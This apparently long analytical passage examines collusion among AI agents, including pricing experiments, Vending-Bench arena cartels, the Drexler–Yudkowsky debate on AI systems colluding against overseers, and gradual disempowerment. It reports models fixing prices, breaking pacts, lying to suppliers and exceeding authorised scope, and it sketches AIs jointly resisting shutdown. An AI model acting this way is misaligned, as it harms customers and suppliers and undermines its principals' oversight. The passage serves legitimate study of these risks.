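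By contrast, Q-learners disrupted the language-model agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Prices never settled, and they stayed 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above it when it kept learning. Garra got a stronger effect by adding a third seller that priced at random around the old competitive level. The two AI agents then charged less than the new competitive price. Part of this effect comes from simply having another seller, and somebody would have to fund one that priced at random.

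### The RealPage case and limits on data

Competition law generally depends on finding an agreement, which is hard to do when agents only watch prices. Schwartz (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, argues that antitrust law is poorly suited to this problem and proposes instead that companies using pricing algorithms have a duty of care. Fisher (2025) points out that "algorithmic collusion" covers several practices, only one of which is AI systems learning on their own to avoid competition.

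RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the US Justice Department objected to its use of competitors' nonpublic information. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the proposed settlement, published in 2026, targeted this use because shared data could enable coordination. The case did not depend on showing that an AI agent had learned to collude.

The experiments give this approach some support. Hiding the rival's price history from one agent reduced the excess price from 22% to 7%, and hiding rivals' prices from both agents roughly halved it in Bichler and colleagues' tests. But the agents in these experiments used openly posted prices, which a ban on sharing nonpublic data would not hide. The ban would have more effect in markets such as housing or industrial supplies, where firms often negotiate privately and do not know what others charge. Even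 there, the effect could be modest for some models, since GPT-5-mini's excess price was 42% with unequal data. A limit on data might also do little about sellers that all follow the same model, since in Cao and Hu's theory their prices can rise without any seller reacting to a rival.

Rental records show landlords both what their competitors charge and what tenants are willing to pay, so a rule against sharing them would make it harder to judge demand as well as to coordinate prices.

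### Coordination on behalf of principals

Language-model agents can jointly keep prices high without exchanging messages or being instructed to do so, sometimes within a few dozen rounds. Whether they can enforce those prices is much less certain. Either way, the agents in these experiments were trying to maximise profit, as their principals had asked, and customers bore the cost.

Sometimes the sellers lost as well. Lee found four Gemini markets where prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00 and each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. The agents described this outcome as stable and cooperative. Keeping prices there was a mistake, and nothing suggests that the agents gained from it at their principals' expense. A perfectly faithful agent of the same ability could have made the same mistake, so the lost profit does not count as agency loss.

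The patience condition can apply to disloyal agents, but with different payoffs. In the earlier contest, the maker of kitchen scales pays a prize of about 333 to a purchasing agent that hits its target when the other misses. Each agent expects 10 after costs if both search thoroughly, and 70 if both shirk. An agent that searched thoroughly while the other shirked would hit the target 90% of the time, but 57% of the time both agents would hit it, because they share some of their luck. It would therefore have a 33% chance of winning the prize, worth 110 on average, or 100 after the search cost of 10. If the contest is repeated, both can keep shirking when their patience is at least (100 − 70)/(100 − 10), or one third.

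This threshold is lower than the one in Lee's market, but purchasing agents would face two obstacles that pricing agents do not. First, they cannot easily see how hard the other is working. If a return to honest work had only a one-in-ten chance of being noticed, the threshold would rise to 0.83. Second, they would have to want the prize for themselves, or for their provider, more than they wanted cheap boxes for the firm. The pricing experiments could not reveal such a preference because each agent could pursue only its principal's profit. A test of loyalty would have to let the agents gain by searching less, and then check whether they avoided competing with each other.

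## Explicit agreements among AI agents, for and against their principals

Agents that can write to each other can propose a price, ask for a promise and complain when a rival breaks it, rather than guess the rival's intentions from its prices. Messages make agreements easier to reach, but they also leave a record investigators can read, whereas tacit coordination may leave only the prices. Most agreements researchers have seen AI agents make were meant to earn money for the agents' owners at customers' expense.

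### Price agreements between vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, runs two versions of a business simulation. In the solo version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and answers complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Only the arena can show collusion, because a model in the solo version has no rivals.

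An early arena result came in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a high markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, still fixed prices, but less often. In one case it considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It often threatened a price war against sellers that went below an agreed price. At other times it turned down a deal as risky and probably against the rules, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on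 ethical grounds. An agent that refuses only because a deal is risky may accept when it thinks nobody is checking.

Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which only Fable 5 proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. Because five runs are few, Andon Labs ran 24 more in separate business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of its emails were about coordination, so the higher volume does not explain the whole difference.

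The three models in the July arena round were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, each knew that the others were AI systems but saw them only under human pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

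Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena runs. It broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts show that the agreements were fragile, but they don't measure each model's reliability, since a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Even a fragile agreement can cost customers money. After both sellers had broken one agreement, they were charging a cent less than the agreed minimum and 64 cents more than the drinks cost them.

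Opus 5 also tried to control its rivals' prices without a cartel, by selling goods wholesale and offering discounts only to rivals that kept their retail prices where it wanted them. It also planned to install a second machine, although its task was to run one. The cartels arguably served the owner's goal of making money, but the second machine would have gone beyond what the owner had authorised.

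Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported no collusion in four arena games. Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected it about thirty times. However, all three models deceived suppliers. In a solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

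The suppliers, not the owner, lost money through these lies. A model that has stopped colluding may therefore still be dishonest, and a firm might reasonably wonder whether an agent that gives suppliers made-up quotes would do the same to its own principal.

It is not clear that the cartels made much money. The table compares average final balances in the two versions, using TechFeed's figures for the July arena and Andon Labs' for the rest.

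| Model | Round | Alone | In the arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Every model earned less when it had rivals. The two July models, which made price agreements, ended with 63% and 77% of their solo balances. The September models, which made none, ended with 73–88%. The models and their rivals were different in each round, so the comparison does not prove that collusion was unprofitable, but there is no sign that it restored monopoly profits.

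A real owner would also face legal risk, because an agent that fixes prices by email creates written evidence against the company it works for. If the owner never asked for a cartel and later has to pay a fine, the agent has caused an agency loss even though it was trying to raise profits.

### Playing a game and knowing it

The models often knew that they were in a simulation, which could push the results in either direction. Fable 5 described price-fixing as wrong "even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Knowing that no real customer would pay more may have made collusion easier to justify. But some models behaved well because they suspected that the simulation would punish them.

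The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 finished 12th in the solo test in November, after a year of questioning whether each event was part of an exam. It recalled the paper describing the test and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. A model that treats events as possible tests may behave quite differently in a real shop.

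Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, does not think awareness is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably can. Real businesses would give better evidence. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world, but several have sold almost nothing, so they have had little chance to fix prices.

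### Sellers with and without a private channel

The vending-machine agents could always email each other, so the arena results don't isolate the effect of messages. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) tested this effect more directly. In a continuous double auction, sellers post the prices they would accept, buyers post the prices they would pay, and a trade takes place whenever a buyer's price reaches a seller's. Human traders in such auctions usually settle close to the competitive price, even when there are few of them.

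The sellers in this experiment were language-model agents that could message one another in some markets and only watch the bids and trades in others. They colluded more when they could communicate, although the tendency varied by model. Pressure from authority figures, whether they were watching the agents or urging them to get results quickly, also affected collusion.

A double auction makes collusion difficult in several ways. Suppose five box suppliers each have a cost of 80 and would like to sell at 100. Each can undercut the others at any moment, and buyers can wait for one of them to do so. If the suppliers can message each other, they can agree on a minimum price before trading starts and ask about any lower offer. Without messages, they would have to find that minimum by trial and error while each loses sales. Blocking private messages should therefore prevent more collusion in a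 fast market with many traders than in a market like Lee's, where four Claude agents came close to the monopoly profit without communicating.

### A pact to shirk

Agents can use the same tools against the people they work for. Suppose the maker of kitchen scales offers a prize of 20 to whichever of two purchasing agents finds cheaper boxes. A thorough search costs an agent 5. An agent that searches always beats one that shirks, and a coin toss settles a tie. Each agent's expected gain is:

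| | Rival searches | Rival shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | 5 | 15 |
| Agent shirks | 0 | 10 |

An agent gains 5 by searching, whatever its rival does. If the agents meet only once and cannot enforce a promise, both will search and each will expect 5. If they could agree to shirk, each would expect 10, and the firm would still pay 20 but get two careless searches.

Breaking this pact earns an agent 15, so the pact needs enforcement. In a repeated contest, the threat of a return to competition is enough if the agents' patience is at least 0.5. A side deal can enforce the pact even in a single contest. If an agent that breaks the pact has to pay the other 6, it keeps 9, less than the 10 it would get by shirking as agreed.

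The firm could offer a reward to an agent that exposes the pact, and give the other agent nothing. Silence is worth 10 to each agent, so a reward of 11 would be enough if they could not pay each other. If they can, the other agent will pay up to 10 for silence, so the reward has to be more than 20. But with a reward that large, the agents could both shirk, let one report the other, and share the money.

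When agents can make side payments freely, the firm has to consider what the pair earns together. The contest always pays out 20, so the pair gains 5 each time one of them shirks. To prevent this, the firm's total payment has to fall by at least 5 for each careless search. For example, it could pay 20 in total for two good results, slightly less than 15 for one and slightly less than 10 for none. No side deal would then leave the agents better off than honest work would.

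This kind of payment is called a collusion-proof contract. Its drawback is that the firm has to recognise a good result without comparing the two agents, which is the difficulty the contest was meant to avoid.

### When the supervisor joins in

A firm might instead hire a third agent to check the other two. Tirole (1985) analysed what happens when the checker can also make a side deal, in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the working paper behind a well-known 1986 article. The model is a three-level hierarchy of principal, supervisor and agent. Only the agent produces anything, and the supervisor's job is to report on the agent's work to the principal.

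In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts and an engineer tests a sample of them. The firm cannot observe the quality of the parts directly. If the firm can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, it can give the engineer a fixed salary. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the firm can reduce the worker's pay when the engineer reports many faulty parts.

Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer. A bad report would cost the worker money, so the worker is willing to give the engineer some of that money in return for a good report. The engineer then reports few faults whatever the sample shows, and the firm learns nothing. In this extreme case, the firm would do better not to hire the engineer.

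The firm can respond by paying the engineer for damaging reports. If a damaging report would cost the worker 10, the worker will offer at most 10 to suppress it, so the firm has to pay the engineer at least that much for making it. If one sample in ten leads to such a report, this costs the firm an average of 1 per sample. The firm could recover the cost by lowering the engineer's salary by 1, but the engineer's income would then depend on luck. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* describes this as a trade-off between giving the supervisor a reason to resist collusion and insuring them against risk. The paper's 2004 abstract adds that the resulting costs depend on how much is at stake. Paying for damaging reports also works only if the engineer can't invent faults.

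Tirole notes that hidden rewards usually take forms other than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French public organisations, in which foremen mostly sided with their workers and were a poor source of information about them. AI agents could exchange favours too. A purchasing agent might send paid work to the auditing agent, or keep its records in a form that makes the audit easy. If one provider supplies both agents, they may not need to exchange anything, because either one's gains go to the same company.

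Side deals are harder to arrange when agents have private information. Laffont and Martimort's *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (1997) models this with an imaginary go-between that proposes the side deal without knowing what each agent knows. It has to offer terms that each agent will accept and that give each a reason to tell the truth. Otherwise, an agent with low costs, for instance, may pretend to have high costs to get a larger share.

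They found that if one agent's private information reveals nothing about the other's, the principal can prevent collusion at no extra cost, but only if it can offer the two agents different contracts. In a later paper, they showed that collusion is costly to the principal when the agents' private information is correlated. This is a problem for firms that rely on relative performance evaluation, which is most useful when agents face the same conditions. Two copies of one model might also have less private information than two human employees, which could make a side deal easier to negotiate.

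### Remedies from human institutions

People have dealt with cartels and corrupt officials for centuries. Idowu and colleagues sort the remedies into sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance, and consider how each might apply to AI agents.

Sanctions work on people because fines and prison sentences hurt them. A firm can switch off an agent that breaks the rules, but other copies will keep running, and the provider can release a slightly altered version under a new name. Penalties on the provider seem more promising, for the same reason a bond from the provider would be.

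Leniency programmes spare the first cartel member to confess from punishment, so each member worries that another will confess first. Agents in the arena had a simple version of this because they could report unfair behaviour to management, though management never acted on the reports. GPT-5.6 Sol reported Opus 5 for charging $2.14, after doing the same thing itself. A real whistleblowing channel would need someone to investigate reports, or agents could use it to harm honest rivals.

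Monitoring is more likely to detect explicit agreements than tacit ones, because explicit agreements leave messages to read. In the arena, the models wrote openly about their cartels. Agents that expected someone to read their messages might hide agreements inside ordinary business correspondence, so a monitor should also look at how they behave. If two purchasing agents always become careless in the same month, the monitor should read their messages more closely, even if the messages seem innocent.

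Market design can prevent agents from finding a partner to collude with. The maker of kitchen scales could keep its two purchasing agents from learning each other's identity, and send their reports to an auditor chosen at random. Tirole makes a similar argument for short relationships, which give a supervisor and an agent less time to exchange favours. He suggests this may be one reason organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. A firm can replace an AI auditor every day at very little cost. But the new auditor lacks the old one's knowledge of the business, and if it is another copy of the same model, it may accept the same deal.

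Economists disagree about how much discretion to give supervisors. Tirole's theory helps explain why large organisations rely on impersonal rules, which leave supervisors with fewer favours to sell. But *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent them from colluding with the workers below them. The result holds where collusion reduces the organisation's total surplus and the parties have private information.

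### Drexler's case for many different systems

AI agents have already sided with one another against the people evaluating them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the most notable case, at OpenAI in July 2026. The dispute over whether people can prevent this among much more capable systems predates these cases. Some AI safety researchers have dismissed using AI systems to check each other because they expect the systems to collude.

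Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that this dismissal was a mistake. He had made much the same case in an earlier technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and returned to it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligence. He answers that collusion gets harder as the number of systems grows and as they differ more in abilities, knowledge, situations and roles.

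Suppose a firm asks 20 AI systems whether new software is safe to install. Different developers trained the systems on different data. Some propose answers, while others earn a reward only by finding mistakes in them. None can contact the others privately or remember earlier rounds. To deceive the firm, each system would have to work out that the others were willing to lie, settle on the same lie as them, and trust that none would expose it. Honest systems do not need to coordinate, because they can all give the same answer by reporting the truth.

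If each of 20 agents would independently keep to a dishonest pact 90% of the time, the chance that all of them would is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. One defector is enough to expose the pact if it can give the firm evidence that the firm can check. If all 20 are copies of one model and always make the same choice, the chance that they all keep to the pact is 90%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how different the agents are, and real models' mistakes have been more alike than the number of models would suggest.

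Drexler also had in mind systems that answer questions or carry out limited tasks, and need not have long-term goals of their own. A system whose goals are limited to the present question has little to gain from a pact that brings benefits next year, while a purchasing agent with lasting memory and authority has more to gain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, made the best-known objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate and leave people out. They might not need a private channel, because each could predict the others' reasoning and choose to cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. People could not join because they cannot predict a superintelligence's reasoning in the same way. On this view, any plan that depends on setting such systems against one another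 assumes they will fail to notice an arrangement that benefits all of them.

Giving the systems conflicting goals would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose two AI systems each want to control all of the world's computers, and people plan to switch both of them off. Each system would prefer an even chance of control to the certainty of being switched off. They could agree to stop the people first and toss a coin afterwards. They disagree completely about who should end up in control, but both still gain from the pact. (They would also have to trust the coin toss, since the stronger of the two might prefer to fight.)

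Drexler wanted critics to state their assumptions explicitly rather than make general claims about clever agents. This is fair, because Yudkowsky's objection depends on the systems having lasting goals, predicting each other accurately and having something to gain by cooperating. Drexler's design is meant to remove all three conditions. It might succeed with systems somewhat more capable than people but fail with systems far more capable. The number of systems probably matters too, since two systems in a debate have only each other to persuade, while a pact among hundreds could fail if any one of them defected.

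There is also the practical objection that building many different systems, keeping them apart and giving each a narrow role costs more than building one general system, so a less careful developer could build a general system first. Drexler replies that systems with limited tasks could be used early to strengthen defences, for example by planning for attacks, so that more dangerous systems would have fewer opportunities later.

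The vending-machine results fit Drexler's view that pacts are fragile, since models that had just agreed on a price broke the agreement for a one-cent advantage. But each of those models was competing for its own final balance, and none could verify what the others would do, whereas Yudkowsky's objection is about systems that can.

### An agreement to slow down

Idowu and colleagues note that harmful collusion can be hard to separate from useful cooperation. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 against four AI companies raises this problem for the companies themselves.

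On 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow development of their most capable models until safety research could catch up. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei thought that, for certain conversations about safety, the companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver.

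Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and contains no leaked documents, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The subscribers treat the essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

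The complainants object to the companies slowing down together, not to a company slowing down by itself, as Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports. Supporters of the slowdown see this as the central difficulty, since a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to the others. The complaint itself quotes a July statement in which employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

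The slowdown counts as collusion between these rivals only if it involves coordination, a joint gain and a victim. Whether the companies coordinated is partly for the court to decide, because people can publicly support the same proposal without promising each other anything. A slowdown could benefit the companies jointly by letting each spend less on research without falling behind. They would also gain from avoiding a catastrophe, but so would nearly everyone else.

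The hardest part of applying the definition is deciding whether anybody loses, because that depends on facts about AI risk. The subscribers say they lose, because they are paying for products that will improve more slowly. But the agreement is also supposed to protect them. A subscriber who loses $50 worth of improvements still gains on balance if the slowdown removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of a loss worth more than $500,000 to that person. If every subscriber gains on balance, the agreement does not count as collusion against them. If the risk is much smaller than the companies believe, or the slowdown does little to reduce it, the agreement leaves the subscribers worse off.

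The looser definition, which requires only one outsider to be strictly worse off, would avoid this calculation. But almost any safety agreement would then count as collusion, since some customer would always have preferred the earlier release.

Antitrust lawyers are divided along similar lines. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies chose their words badly. Competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose, so the companies might have done better to propose joint safety procedures and let any delay follow from them.

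The same article describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on emissions technology, agreed not to go beyond the legal requirements, and were fined a total of about $1 billion. Both this agreement and the one among AI companies limit how much rivals improve their products. But the carmakers held back an improvement that would have protected the public, while the AI companies want to delay improvements they consider dangerous. A rule against all agreements to slow improvement would prohibit both.

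Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that no agreement is needed, because customers will never buy a dangerous product and companies therefore have every reason to fix their models. This argument relies on competition to make models safe, which works best when customers can recognise the danger and would suffer from it themselves. Customers might well keep using a model that is useful to them and slightly dangerous to everyone else.

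US officials have mostly resisted a special exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, compared regulation combined with an exemption to "moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said genuine cooperation on safety does not need an exemption because the law does not forbid it. A 2014 official policy already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks. It does not clearly cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which the subscribers are complaining about.

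A slowdown could help or harm a firm that delegates work to AI agents. The firm would have longer to test one generation of models before the next arrived, which would make its comparisons more useful. But a better rival would also take longer to replace a provider whose agent serves customers badly. Much would depend on whether the companies continued to compete on price and reliability. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the four companies had made an agreement.

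## How losses compound when rivalry fails

Competition disciplines agents less when they share the same faults, when cartels form, or when principals cannot judge the work. Each of these problems leaves the principal with a loss on every job. A firm can tolerate a loss that stays the same size, but the case for competition also assumes that agents and providers do not turn their rents into power that outlasts the contest. If they do, this year's loss can make next year's larger, and principals may end up with less even though their agents produce more.

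### A smaller share of a larger total

Suppose a share *x* of what agents produce goes to rents and waste, and principals keep the remaining 1 − *x*. If output is 100 and *x* is 10%, principals keep 90. Over the next year, output grows by 5%, to 105, but *x* rises to 20%, so principals keep 0.8 × 105, or 84.

If output grows at rate *g* while the lost share goes from *x*₁ to *x*₂, principals end up worse off when

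(1 − *x*₂)(1 + *g*) < 1 − *x*₁

With 5% growth and a lost share of 10% to begin with, the break-even point is 14.3%.

Principals would probably notice a fall from 90 to 84, but a slower rise in *x* is harder to spot. If *x* starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point a year while output still grows by 5% a year, principals get richer every year for 69 years, until they have almost seven times what they started with. Their total then stops growing and reaches zero 21 years later. People would surely respond at some point in those 90 years, but rising wealth is still poor evidence that *x* is under control.

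*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two outcomes that resemble the two parts of this path. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. This could happen even if *x* stays constant. For example, principals' income might rise by 5% while the price of land and energy doubles. If land and energy make up a fifth of their spending, their usual purchases then cost 20% more.

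Official figures may also count some losses as output. When the kitchen-scale maker's agent pays for needless trucking, the trucking adds to GDP. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model work that passes automated tests but doesn't do what people wanted. They multiply the amount of agent work by the share that nobody reliably checks and by how far agents have drifted from human intent.

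For example, suppose agents do 100 units of work, people check 80% of it, and the drift is 0.1. The loss is 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2. Now suppose agents do ten times as much work, people can check only 40% of it, and the drift doubles. The loss is 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 120, which is 12% of the work instead of 2%, and measured output has risen throughout. In the model, the loss stays bounded if checking keeps pace with the agents. Catalini and colleagues expect this to be difficult, partly because people learn to check expert work by first doing junior work, which firms are automating.

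### Losses along a chain

An AI agent often delegates in turn. The purchasing agent might hire a second agent to find suppliers, and the second might hire a third to read catalogues. If ten layers each lose 5% of the value that reaches them, the principal gets 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the original value. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if each step loses 3% of the principal's intent, five agents lose 14.1% of it and ten lose 26.3%.

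Better competition for the top job helps very little. If the firm finds a purchasing agent that loses 1% instead of 5%, it still gets only about 62%, because the nine layers below still lose 5% each. Cutting the loss to 1% in all ten layers would give it 90%, but agents, not the firm, choose who works in the lower layers.

Longer chains can raise *x* even if no agent gets worse. If a firm has three layers that each lose 5%, it receives about 86 of every 100 units its agents produce. If it moves to ten such layers and its agents produce 130 units instead, it receives about 78. A firm that could measure what it received in both cases would go back to three layers, but it may see only the extra production.

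The calculation assumes that the losses are separate and that nobody repairs them. An agent that can read the firm's original instructions might correct a mistake made higher up. A bias that all the layers share may also compound less than ten different biases would. If the top agent has already steered an order to a favoured marketplace, the next agent, which favours the same marketplace, has no reason to redirect it.

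One remedy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is to give each agent no more authority than the agent above it has. If the purchasing agent can spend $10,000, no agent below it can spend more. This limits the damage from a single bad decision but does not stop a steady loss at every step. Monitoring each layer might, but the monitor is also an agent and adds losses of its own.

### What it takes to keep a rent

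A rent gives an AI system lasting power only if the system keeps it. The system would need somewhere to store the gain, and it or a successor with the same aims would still have to be running when the gain became useful. It would also need goals beyond its current task, and its principal would have to be unable or unwilling to take the gain back. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson noted that whether AI systems could save and accumulate capital depends on how markets and property rights work. But even an agent that cannot legally own anything could build up a reserve in its principal's name if nobody checked.

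According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but this is likely to change in economies where agents act for many people, organisations and other agents. An agent with no aims of its own can still waste a firm's money, but it has no reason to set any aside.

If the provider takes the rent, the AI system needs none of these things, because the provider already has bank accounts, lawyers and plans for next year. The premise about lasting power can therefore fail with ordinary software and an ordinary commercial motive. The rent then passes from the firm to the provider's shareholders, so people as a whole may be no poorer, apart from any waste. This problem differs from the one in Christiano's scenario and needs different remedies. Kulveit and colleagues list limits on AI ownership of assets among possible safeguards. Such limits could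 stop an agent from saving for itself, but they would not affect what its provider earns.

### How rents can produce more rents

A principal can discipline an agent only if the rules allow the principal to leave and it has reliable information and another agent to switch to. Money can weaken all three conditions, and *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how this might happen. Once a firm has cut its workforce and reorganised around AI, the leading providers can raise their prices and take much of the firm's profit. They can spend this money on lobbying, political donations and persuasion, then use their influence to win exemptions and take over more of the economy. They could also punish a critic by supplying a deliberately weakened agent, which the critic would find hard to prove.

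Whether losses level off or keep growing depends on how much one year's loss adds to the next. Suppose the share of output lost each year is 5% plus *r* times the previous year's lost share. The lost share settles at 10% if *r* is 0.5, 25% if *r* is 0.8, and 50% if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1, it rises by five percentage points a year until all output is lost.

In practice *r* would change over time, since new entrants, antitrust cases and public anger all reduce it. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes. Many governments eventually taxed and restricted its products anyway, so even long-lasting industry influence can weaken.

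### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence even if no AI system sought power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot function without them. Companies need workers, who also spend their wages as customers. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP went to labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do this work, institutions have less reason to look after the people who used to do it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

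It also argues that competition can drive the loss. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that hands its decisions to AI, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Suppose two makers of kitchen scales each earn 100. Handing more decisions to AI agents lets a firm take 10 from its rival but costs it 4 in agency losses:

| | Rival keeps control | Rival hands over |
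|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps control | 100 | 90 |
| Firm hands over | 106 | 96 |

Rivalry between the firms makes them hand over. Each does better by doing so, whatever the other does, and both end up with 96. Rivalry among the agents could help by reducing the agency loss. If that loss fell from 4 to 1, both firms would end up with 99.

Attempts to fix one institution can weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and uses the money to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

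These arguments are plausible, but most of the evidence for them is historical analogy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for leaving the social mechanisms underdeveloped. Norway has a large oil income and remains a democracy, which suggests that a country's initial institutions matter a lot. People might also keep their influence by owning the capital that AI systems work with. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this and cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

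### Competition policy as a remedy

Carvalho makes competition policy a central remedy. In recent decades, regulators have mostly asked whether a merger would harm consumers, for example by raising prices. Carvalho wants them to return to an older aim of US antitrust law, which was to prevent private companies from gaining enough economic power to threaten democracy.

This would require different measurements. A common index of concentration adds up the squares of firms' market shares. Five equal purchasing services score 0.20, and a merger between two of them raises the score to 0.28. But if all five run on one company's model, the same index applied to model suppliers is already 1. Carvalho also proposes measuring who controls whom. One investor could control companies worth $300 billion through a chain of majority stakes while being entitled to only about 30% of their profits.

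Genuine competition and free entry would let users easily leave a distorted AI system. Carvalho thought this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, inexpensive open model in January 2025, and open-weight models have since trailed the best closed ones by only months. Power could still concentrate elsewhere in the AI industry, just as platforms such as Google and Amazon, rather than the suppliers of network equipment, profited most from the internet.

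Carvalho expects the AI industry to be the main obstacle, through lobbying, legal defence and influence over how officials think. The remedy would therefore work best before the industry's rents have grown large. Governments might also protect a few leading companies to compete with China.

More rivalry among providers reduces the rent on each task, but it also makes AI agents cheaper, which gives firms more reason to use them. Competition policy would therefore not remove the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Carvalho concludes that elites could stop needing workers even if the AI industry were competitive, and so also proposes political reforms, such as choosing some legislators by lot.

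### Reasons to expect smaller losses

Hanson's proportional scaling means that *x* stays roughly constant. At a constant 10%, principals in the opening example would have 94.5 after a year of 5% growth. A constant *x* is a reasonable starting assumption, since nothing in the arithmetic makes it rise and cheaper monitoring could make it fall. But Hanson's argument is strongest for a single relationship between a principal and an agent. Losses across an economy can grow faster than output if delegation chains get longer or agents use their rents to buy influence, even when each relationship follows his rule.

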